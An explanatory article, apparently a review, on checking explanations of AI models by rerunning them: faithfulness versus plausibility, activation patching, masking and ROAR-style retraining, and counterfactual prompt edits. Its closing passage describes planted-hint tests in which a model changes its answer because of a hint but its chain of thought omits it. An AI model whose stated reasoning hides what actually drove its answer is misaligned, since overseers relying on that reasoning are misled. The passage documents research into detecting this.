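# Checking an explanation of an AI model by running it back through the model

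## What it means to test an explanation by rerunning the model

An explanation of an AI model's output is any statement of what produced it. It may be a set of words in the input, a reason in prose, or an account of the parts of the model that produced it. One way to check an explanation is a rerun test, which means changing the supposed cause, running the model again, and seeing whether the new output matches the explanation's prediction.

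Most AI models in use today are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a series of stages called layers. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude converts words into long lists of numbers and produces words again at the end (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The list at one layer for one position in the text is called an activation. Each layer computes new activations from earlier ones, and the last layer produces a score or probability for each possible output. The network learned these steps in training rather than getting them from a programmer, so researchers who want to recover them have to work backwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as it would apply to an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break it into parts, propose a role for each part, and then test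 whether the proposals are right. Tests that rerun the model belong to that last step.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can sound right but be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. Earlier work had often conflated the two. A program trained to imitate human-written explanations may produce very plausible ones, but nothing in its training ties them to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake it for the real basis of the prediction.

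An explanation's usefulness is also a poor guide to whether it reflects how the model works. A system might highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task, because the sensible-looking highlights would lead them to trust the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Reading an explanation closely doesn't settle the matter either, because judging it would require already understanding the model, and anyone who did would not need an explanation. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) warns that even an established method that scores words by importance may do no better than pointing at random words.

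A researcher with full access to a network can read every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabeled, and there is generally no known correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. Tests of faithfulness are therefore proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) restates this point for current language models. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the process behind it, so the two will not match on some inputs. It makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

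### From an explanation to a prediction

The reasoning behind rerun tests goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that one event depends on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the version that researchers apply to networks:

effect of z = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

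Here x is the input, z is some part of the model, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer. In the ordinary run, z has its natural value z₁. In the rerun, the experimenter forces z to be z₂, and "do" marks this forcing. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is 0.7.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first represents "Texas" internally and uses that to reach "Austin". If so, replacing the Texas component with one for California should change the answer to California's capital. The researchers made the replacement, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld value this check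 because it is independent: if the explanation had been wrong, the model could have given a different answer.

Every such test involves three choices. The first is what to change. A tester can hide input words (masking), alter one fact in the prompt (a counterfactual edit), or copy an activation from one run into another (activation patching). Causal scrubbing replaces many activations at once, and other methods search a network for the variables of a proposed algorithm. Autoencoders rebuild an activation, either from a learned dictionary (sparse autoencoders) or from a description in words (natural language autoencoders).

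The tester must then decide what to put in the empty place. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the common options for activations: zeros, the average over a dataset, or the value from another input. This choice affects what the test can reveal. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" help locate the parts that handle the landmark, while activations from the same sentence in Italian help locate the parts that handle the language. Zeros remove both kinds of information, so a drop in performance doesn't show which one mattered.

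Finally, the tester scores the result, for example by recording whether the answer changes or how far its probability moves, on one rerun or across thousands. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use a closely related division in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They rewrite each of eight published criteria as a set of comparisons, a rule for assessing each comparison, and a rule for combining the results. All eight criteria apply to explanations that select or score parts of the input, and some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

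### Three models that agree on all the data

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1). Three different functions fit these data perfectly. "Both" outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, "either" outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and "copy the first" ignores the second input.

| Input | Occurs in the data | "Both" | "Either" | "Copy the first" |
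|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No amount of real data can distinguish the three models, but two edits to the input (1,1) can. Setting the second input to 0 makes the models output 0, 1 and 1, respectively. Setting the first input to 0 instead makes them output 0, 1 and 0, so each model gives a different pair of answers across the two edits.

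The test cannot distinguish between the models if it allows only combinations of inputs that occur in the data. A cautious tester might impose this limit on the grounds that (1,0) and (0,1) are nonsense inputs. But in the data, the second input is always 1 when the first is 1, so the only allowed replacement is the value it already has, and the edit changes nothing in any of the models.

The edits from (1,1) test whether each input is necessary for an output of 1, by switching it off and checking whether the output changes. A tester can also start from (0,0) and switch on one input at a time to test whether each is sufficient. Each input is necessary but not sufficient in "both", and sufficient but not necessary in "either". In "copy the first", the first input is necessary and sufficient, and the second is neither.

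Heimersheim and Nanda make the same distinction for activations. Copying an activation from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. Neither result implies the other. The direction matters in practice because an output can depend on two components together or on either one alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that if an output needs both components, restoring one has no visible effect, so a search that restores components one at a time finds at most one of the pair.

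The disagreement that Shanklin and colleagues describe also appears in the small example. Take the explanation "the first input mattered" for the output on (1,1), with 0 as the filler. One common score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the output when the tester removes the inputs listed as important, and a large drop supports the explanation. Another, sufficiency, is the drop when the tester keeps only those inputs, and a small drop supports the explanation. For "either", both drops are 0, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness and scores perfectly on sufficiency. For "both", the two drops are 1, so it scores perfectly on comprehensiveness and fails on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to the explanation itself. A bare list of important inputs can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A tester has to decide which is meant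 before any score means much.

### Inputs that training never covered

The informative edits in the example produce inputs for which training provided no right answer. This problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or internal states in a test and those in training or normal use.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a clear example of the problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A model learns to rate single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, a tester replaces it with a special mask symbol. Every masked input is therefore the same symbol, which never appeared in training. The model still rates it, but that rating depends largely on the random numbers used at the start of training and on settings such as regularisation strength. Every importance score is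 the difference between a word's rating and this more or less accidental one.

This doesn't mean the measurement is wrong. Hase and colleagues point out that, for a single trained model, the output changed because someone replaced the input. Asking what the model would have done if masks had been familiar means asking about a different model. Their objection is to how people interpret importance scores. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but it also depends partly on the random seed.

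Filling in removed features with unsuitable values can distort an explanation, and sometimes the error can be measured. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) made artificial datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all the features were near 0 or all were near 1. In an outlier, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest, so those five were the known reason for calling it an outlier. The detectors they trained made no mistakes. They then scored each feature by keeping some features of a point and filling in the others from randomly chosen points. The resulting explanations failed to rank the five features at the top in a quarter of cases with the least noise in the data, and in two thirds with the most. Filling in features this way had mixed values near 0 with values near 1, which created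 new outliers. The error rate fell sharply when the fill-in values fit the features that were kept.

Edits to activations carry the same risk. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common techniques all produced internal states that differed from the natural ones (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

### False explanations that pass, true explanations that fail

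A rerun test can pass a false explanation or fail a true one. As an example of the first error, imagine a network that copies its first input to the output. It also has an extra part that does nothing when the two inputs agree and forces the output to 0 when they differ. Its answers match the "both" column of the table in every row. Suppose someone proposes that the network answered 1 on (1,1) by combining two pieces of evidence. Setting either input to 0 gives 0, as predicted, but the extra part never contributed anything on real data, and the edit switched it on. Grant and colleagues build artificial examples inside networks in which replacing an activation triggers a pathway that is inactive in normal use, and the output still agrees with the hypothesis. They call such behaviour "misleadingly confirmatory".

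True explanations often fail this test because of redundancy. In "either", the first input is enough to produce a 1, but a tester who removes it sees no change because the second input also produces a 1. Redundancy in language models is messier. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the component that normally does a task. One study found that the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was. Removing both inputs of "either" at once exposes the redundancy without any distribution shift, because (0,0) is an ordinary input.

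Distribution shift can also make a true explanation fail the test. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label pictures "dog" when many of their pixels are blacked out. If the dog in a photograph is blacked out, such a classifier may still label the picture "dog", even if it relied on the animal in the intact picture.

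### What the function uses and what produced the behaviour

Much of the argument over realistic and unrealistic edits comes from treating two questions as one. The first is which inputs the function uses, which includes how the model would respond to inputs it will never be given. The second is what produced the model's behaviour on real data, so it concerns only the cases that occur.

To answer the question about the function, we should set an input to a value whether or not it fits with the other inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends this choice with the "copy the first" model. It uses Shapley values, which are computed by revealing the inputs one at a time and crediting each with the average change it makes to the expected output, over all possible orders. Before any input is revealed, the expected output is 1/2. Suppose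 the second input is revealed first and is 1. With realistic fillers, the first input must then also be 1, so the expected output rises to 1. If the second input is revealed after the first, it adds nothing. Its average credit is therefore 1/4, although the function never uses it. With fillers drawn without regard to the known input, its credit is 0, which is correct. The realistic calculation gives each input 1/4 in all three models, because it only evaluates them on (0,0) and (1,1).

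Frye and colleagues regard that indifference as a virtue, and support their view with an experiment on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The altered network gave the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. With unrealistic fillers, the measured importance of sex fell to zero, which would reassure an auditor even though the network treated real people almost the same as before. Realistic fillers gave similar explanations for the two networks, because other columns still carried information about sex. An auditor who cares about how the model treats actual applicants needs the realistic version, but it cannot show whether the model uses the sex column or infers sex from other columns.

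*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two kinds of filler agree only when the inputs are independent of each other. In most data, the inputs are not independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice of filler should depend on the application. They tested both kinds. For a loan model, they set the features that each method ranked highest for an applicant to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking from unrealistic fillers, which credits only features the model uses. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking from realistic fillers recovered more of those 40 genes, because it spread credit over genes that vary together.

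Both trials used linear models, which apply one formula to every input, natural or not. A deep network may not treat natural and unnatural inputs the same way, so its output after a forced edit is still good evidence about the function but weaker evidence about what happened on the original input.

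## Masking the inputs an explanation calls important

Many explanations score each word or pixel by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest way to test such an explanation is to mask the inputs it scores highest. If the scores are right, this should change the output more than masking the same number of other inputs.

### Curves and scores

A deletion curve starts from the full input. The tester hides the input the explanation ranks highest, then the next, and plots the probability of the original answer against the share of the input hidden. A good ranking makes the curve fall early. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input, and the tester restores inputs from the top of the ranking down, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, credits the standard form of the deletion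 test to Samek and colleagues in 2016. A common variant hides the lowest-ranked inputs first, so the curve should stay high for as long as possible.

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores from the previous section each correspond to one point on such a curve. Let S be the inputs that the explanation selects, x the full input, and p the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

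sufficiency = p(x) − p(x with only S kept)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x with S removed)

Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness support the explanation. Both scores depend on how many inputs S may contain, so Hase and colleagues average each score over several sizes of S. They keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens (the words and word fragments a language model takes as input) for sufficiency, and remove the same shares for comprehensiveness.

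Suppose a model gives the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an explanation selects "superb". With every other word masked, the probability is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. With only "superb" masked, it is 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. If another explanation selects "acting", masking every other word gives 0.60 and masking only that word gives 0.93, so sufficiency is 0.35 and comprehensiveness is 0.02. The explanation that selects "superb" is better on both measures.

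### What fills the gap

How important "superb" looks depends on what replaces it. The tester might use a special symbol called a mask token. Or a language model could fill the gap, probably with another word of praise, because "but" signals a contrast with the thin plot. That word would make the sentence realistic by restoring the evidence the tester meant to remove. The probability might then stay as high as 0.90, comprehensiveness would drop to 0.05, and "superb" would look unimportant.

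Images have the same problem. Setting pixels to zero creates flat patches with sharp edges that photographs don't normally contain. Blurring a region, or interpolating it from its surroundings, avoids the edges but can leave an object recognisable.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, measured how much the choice of filler for hidden inputs matters. They tested classifiers of images, sounds and brain recordings on nine datasets, filling the hidden inputs with zeros, values interpolated from neighbouring inputs, or values from an adversarial copy, which is a version of the input with small changes computed to make the model fail. For each importance method, they hid the highest-ranked inputs first in one series of runs and the lowest-ranked first in another, then scored the gap between the two accuracy curves. The method that scored as most faithful depended on the filler for all six types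 of input feature they tested, such as pixels or frequency bands.

The disagreement was largest for sound classifiers that take spectrograms, which are pictures of frequency over time, as input. A gap of 0 in the table means the ranking did not separate important inputs from unimportant ones.

| Ranking | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.267 | 0.657 | 0.003 |
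| SmoothGrad, ignoring sign | 0.241 | 0.374 | 0.431 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.088 | 0.001 |

The plain gradient scores an input by how fast the model's output changes when that input changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The plain gradient scored best of any method when masked inputs were replaced by interpolation, but did about as well as random when they were replaced with adversarial values.

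A random ranking also tests the filler, because its gap should be 0. With interpolation, the gap in the table was not 0. With zeros, it was further off (by 0.126) for time windows in brain recordings, while with the adversarial filler it stayed within 0.003 of 0 everywhere. In images, hiding random pixels with zeros caused on average 76% of the accuracy loss from hiding the whole image, compared with 53% for adversarial values.

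Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the adversarial filler is less biased, but it may have a bias that a random ranking cannot reveal. The adversarial copy follows the model's gradient, so a ranking by the size of the gradient nearly predicts where the changes will have the most effect. Such rankings did best for four of the six types of feature, perhaps because they resemble the filler rather than because they are more faithful.

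For text, Hase and colleagues compared five fillers on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on each of two tasks, then hid 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random. Because every filler replaced the same tokens, any difference in accuracy came from the filler. Accuracy fell little with mask tokens or with a setting that stops the model from attending to the hidden positions. With zeros, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was up to 10.45 points lower than with mask tokens. Averaging over text sampled from a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best filler, perhaps because a language model given only a fifth of a sentence generates a different sentence.

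### Scores that come from unfamiliar inputs

Even with the gentlest filler, a model's response to unfamiliar masked inputs is still partly a matter of chance, as the previous section explained. Hase and colleagues extend this argument to the tests of explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both subtract the model's probability on a masked input, so chance affects these scores too. Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for explanations and scores that convey something other than what people expect.

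Their search experiments show how easy it is to get a good score. For each input, they tried random selections of tokens, within a budget of about 1,000 model runs, and kept the one that scored best. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, this random search reached an average sufficiency of −1.54 percentage points, meaning the model was on average slightly more confident with a fraction of the words than with all of them. Random search also beat LIME, a popular importance method, on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

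When Hase and colleagues trained models on masked inputs as well as normal ones, the same search did much worse. Its sufficiency score on the sentence task rose to 15.38, and its comprehensiveness score on a set of yes/no questions fell from 55.78 to 31.62. They explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a selection that sends a model's confidence to 0 or 1. A good score from an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence for an explanation, especially one found by searching for good scores.

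### When the mask gives away the answer

A mask can itself carry information. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a bird and the tester turns them grey, the model may still recognise the bird from the outline of the grey area. Accuracy then stays high, so a correct explanation seems to have missed the important pixels. Rong and colleagues analysed this information leak in 2022, and Hsieh and colleagues cite it as one reason why hiding the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked inputs first can lead to different verdicts.

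When the tester keeps the selected inputs instead, the leak can make a bad explanation score well. For example, a selector with access to the model's answer could keep the first word of a review if the answer is positive and the last word if it is negative. The position of the remaining word then reveals the answer, even if neither word influenced the model. A model that has learned this code will recover the answer every time, so the selection will have perfect sufficiency.

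An ordinary model has had no chance to learn such a code, although an outline may still affect its output. The risk is greater if the tester trains a model on inputs masked according to the explanation, as the best-known remedy for distribution shift requires.

### Removing inputs and retraining

That remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed for image classifiers. It has four steps:

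1. Train a model and rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

The new models are trained on images with grey pixels, so grey pixels are no longer outside their training data. If the highlighted pixels hold information that a model cannot learn to get from the other pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does.

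The random baseline alone showed how misleading masking without retraining can be. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the original model's accuracy was 76.68%. It fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but models retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original model's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

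Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, training five models for each setting. The three basic methods were gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the actual image. All three did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of pixel removal, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than a random ranking.

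### The retrained model is a different model

ROAR's weakness is that the retrained model is not the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if removing the top-ranked inputs lowers accuracy after retraining, those inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall, because the retrained model may have learned to use inputs that the original did not use.

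Hooker and colleagues give an artificial example of how far the two models can differ. Each data point has 16 features, and only the first four depend on the label. They tested a deliberately bad ranking that placed the other 12 at the top. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed those 12 features, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR.

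But the formula for the data also adds one shared source of noise to all 16 features. A linear model fitted to these data gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" features because they help it subtract the noise from the other four, so removing them disrupts the original model's calculation. The retrained model instead cancels the noise using only the four features that remain. ROAR's result correctly shows that the data contain enough information without the 12 features, but it does not show that the original model ignored them.

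### Redundant inputs

A faithful explanation can also fail ROAR if the input contains the same information twice. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might rely on "great" alone, and a faithful explanation would rank only that word highly. After the tester masks "great", the retrained model can learn to use "liked" and be just as accurate. When accuracy doesn't fall, the tester cannot tell from ROAR whether the explanation was wrong or the input was redundant.

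Madsen and colleagues' answer, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the ranking after every round of removal. Once "great" is gone and the retrained model relies on "liked", a faithful method should rank "liked" first, so the next round removes it. They tested this on the 16-feature data from Hooker and colleagues, using the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four features the label depends on first, while ordinary ROAR did not.

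They then tested four importance methods on eight text datasets, masking another 10% of the tokens in each round and repeating the training with five random seeds. They scored each curve by the area between it and the curve for random masking, divided by the area that a perfect ranking would produce. A perfect ranking would immediately bring performance down to its level with everything masked. A score of 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than random, and a negative score is worse than random.

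No method scored best on every model and task. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for an LSTM, an older kind of language network, and 56.7% for RoBERTa. The LSTM's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the output, scored 75.4% on one set of artificial reasoning questions but only 15.7% on film reviews. A method's good result on one model and task is therefore little reason to trust it on another.

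Recursive ROAR still leaks information about the correct label. The importance methods explain that label, so they rank "bad" high in negative reviews, where the tester masks it, but it may stay visible in positive reviews. A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. For RoBERTa on one dataset, performance rose slightly when the masked share reached 60%. Madsen and colleagues argue that in their test this leak can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is, because it improves the model's performance after masking.

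They also accept that Recursive ROAR can't support conclusions about any single trained model, because it retrains the model. It measures how well an importance method works for a type of model on a task, across training runs. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model rejected a particular application needs a different test.

### Blurred rankings score better

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), a later critique, found that ROAR also favours rankings that group the removed pixels together. The paper compared two random masks on a dataset of bird photographs, one that removed scattered pixels and one that removed a single rectangle of the same total size. With 30% of each image hidden, retrained models reached 72.7% accuracy with scattered pixels and 43.8% with the rectangle. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a model can infer a missing pixel from those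 around it, but not one in the middle of a large block.

Song and colleagues then blurred rankings from real importance methods, using no other information about the model or the image. On three image datasets, the blurred rankings generally got better ROAR scores. Even without added blur, the smoothness of a method's rankings closely predicted its score. A straight-line fit explained 83 to 96% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of inputs removed. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce the information leaked by the mask's shape.

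Song and colleagues argue that a test of faithfulness should not reward blurring, because blurring cannot add information about the model. This argument is not conclusive, since blurring can also average out noise and so improve the order of the pixels. The random rectangle is stronger evidence, because it contains no information about any model but lowered accuracy by 29 points more than the scattered pixels that serve as ROAR's baseline. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others spread their removals across the image. Part of the winning methods' lead may therefore come from clustering, and a fair baseline would have to be random but equally clustered.

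### Training models to accept masks

Another approach is to train the model on inputs with random masks, chosen independently of any explanation. The model learns to handle missing tokens, but it can't learn to predict the answer from which tokens an explanation selects. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example with 50 to 95% of its tokens hidden at random. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between fillers almost disappeared.

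In their 2024 paper on masked language models, Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to any amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact and hide a random share of each example's tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way did as well on normal inputs as conventionally trained ones, although the larger version sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks.

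Madsen and colleagues also checked whether masked inputs had become familiar to the model. They recorded the model's activations on randomly masked validation data, then tested statistically whether inputs masked according to an explanation produced activations in the same range. After conventional training, masked inputs often failed the test. After training with masks, they passed except on a few datasets when every token was masked. Passing the test does not prove that an input is familiar, but earlier masking studies had not run such a check.

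They then ran the same procedure as in Recursive ROAR, but without retraining. On film reviews, the gradient method scored 40.4%, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR, though the models were trained differently. A ranking made by masking one token at a time and recording the change in the output scored 171.3%. Scores can exceed 100% because this ranking separates words that support the correct answer from words that count against it. Removing the supporting words first leaves the opposing ones, which push the model into a wrong answer.

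The highest score, 187.3%, came from searching for the masking order that does the most damage, which tunes the ranking to the same test that scores it. The score shows that the search worked, but it is evidence of faithfulness only to someone who already accepts damage from masking as the measure of importance.

Unlike the retraining methods, this approach can show which words a particular deployed model depends on, but the developer has to train the model for it in advance. Madsen and colleagues developed it for models that fill in hidden words and left models that generate text one token at a time to future work.

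Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, offer a test for models that already exist. They fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it a little further, on inputs with a limited share of random gaps. They then remove only a random part of the inputs that the explanation selected, and never more than the copy saw missing in training. If the selection contains s of the N inputs, the share of it that they remove is

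min(α, βN/s)

where α is the share they would like to remove and β is the largest share of the whole input hidden during fine-tuning. Take an image of 1,000 pixels with 400 selected, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Removing half of the selection would mean 200 missing pixels, but the copy has never seen more than 100 missing, so the test removes a quarter of the selection instead. One fine-tuned copy can serve for every explanation, which makes the method much cheaper than ROAR.

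To find out whether F-Fidelity works, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality was known. They took the output of an established importance method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of it with noise. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse, these were the results for one image dataset, with explanations from Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heat maps:

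| Test, removing the selected pixels | Agreement with the correct order |
|---|---|
| Masking without retraining | −0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 |

ROAR almost always ranked the noisier explanations higher. When Zheng and colleagues kept the selected pixels and removed others, all three tests ranked the explanations correctly. On two text datasets with an LSTM, even plain masking gave an almost perfect ranking, so whether masking needs a repair depends on the data and the model.

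The noise experiment is also limited, because adding noise makes an explanation less faithful only if it was reasonably faithful to begin with, and ranking six versions of one explanation may be easier than comparing different methods. F-Fidelity also examines a modified copy of the model, although this copy is much closer to the original than a model trained from scratch. It measures how much the copy depends on the selected inputs when a modest part of them is removed.

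### Keeping inputs instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues (AAAI 2026) studied ROAR's most surprising result, that popular methods do worse than random. They reproduced it with three gradient-based methods on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. They attributed much of it to how ROAR treats negative scores.

Many importance methods give a pixel a negative importance score if it counts against the model's answer. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it leaves in place those with strongly negative scores, which can be highly informative. Suppose fur adds 1 to a classifier's score for "cat" and 3 to its score for "dog", and the two scores were equal before. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.12. The fur therefore gets a negative importance score for "cat", although it belongs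 to the cat in the picture. A model retrained on images that still show the fur can learn to recognise cats by it.

One solution is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. In an example with integrated gradients, accuracy after retraining was then 6% below the level for random removal, as expected from a useful explanation. But a good explanation can still score badly if the remaining pixels contain the same information as the removed ones, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and hide the rest. In their terms, ROAR tests whether an explanation finds everything relevant to the task, while keeping the top pixels tests whether it finds inputs that influence the model's decisions. An explanation can pass the second test even if the hidden pixels contain the same information.

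They also avoid most of the retraining. In their fastest version, they freeze all of the model except its last layer, which converts internal features into scores for each class, and fine-tune that layer on the masked images. They use 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of passes through it, which makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also preserves most of the model being explained. The shape of the kept region could still reveal the class, though freezing the other layers limits the model's ability to learn to use that shape.

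Cai and colleagues combine this test with its counterpart, which removes the pixels with the largest scores. They measure the area between the two accuracy curves, which should be close to 0 for a random ranking. On STL10, a set of small photographs, integrated gradients scored 21.67, SmoothGrad 0.92 and the plain gradient −0.41. Integrated gradients also scored highest on the other two small datasets.

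Cai and colleagues take this as support for their tests, because theory led them to expect integrated gradients to do best. That reasoning is partly circular, since the tests are meant to show which methods are good. Integrated gradients also measures each pixel's contribution relative to the same blank value that the tests use as filler, which may give it an advantage. Hooker and colleagues had found that keeping the top pixels and retraining barely separated good methods from bad ones.

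On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.50 for one type of network but only 3.31 for SwinT, a transformer. This time Cai and colleagues attribute the low score to the method rather than the test, and suggest that contributions from interacting inputs may cancel out. Their example is the function (x₁ − x₂)². At the point (1,1), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0,0) gives both inputs a score of 0, because their effects cancel all along the path. But changing just one input to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so a rerun that masks one input at a time would reveal the error.

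## Editing the prompt or the written reasoning

A language model can explain an answer in words, often by citing a fact as the reason for it. A tester can check the explanation with a counterfactual edit that changes only that fact in the prompt. If the fact did decide the answer, the answer should change. This has an advantage over masking because the edited prompt can be ordinary text, with no gaps or filler.

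Editing the prompt can still miss a real cause if another cause is enough to produce the same output. If a model gives low income as its reason for rejecting a loan application, raising the income may not change the decision because a missed payment is also enough for a rejection.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed a general measure called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation was a poor guide to the model's answers, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

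The measure has two parts. Precision is the share of related questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation that covers more varied cases scores higher.

In one test, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it said no. On yes-or-no questions like these, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. To check the measure, Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

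A reader can wrongly predict a model's answer even when the model's explanation is true, because readers fill gaps with their own knowledge. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to answer that pigs can. A model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores could answer no and still be consistent with its explanation.

A correct prediction can also mislead, because the reader might have made it without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests in two phases whether people and language models predict better after seeing the explanation.

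### Planted hints

In another common test, the tester supplies a cause for the model's answer by adding a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", to a multiple-choice question that the model had answered differently. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the tester counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

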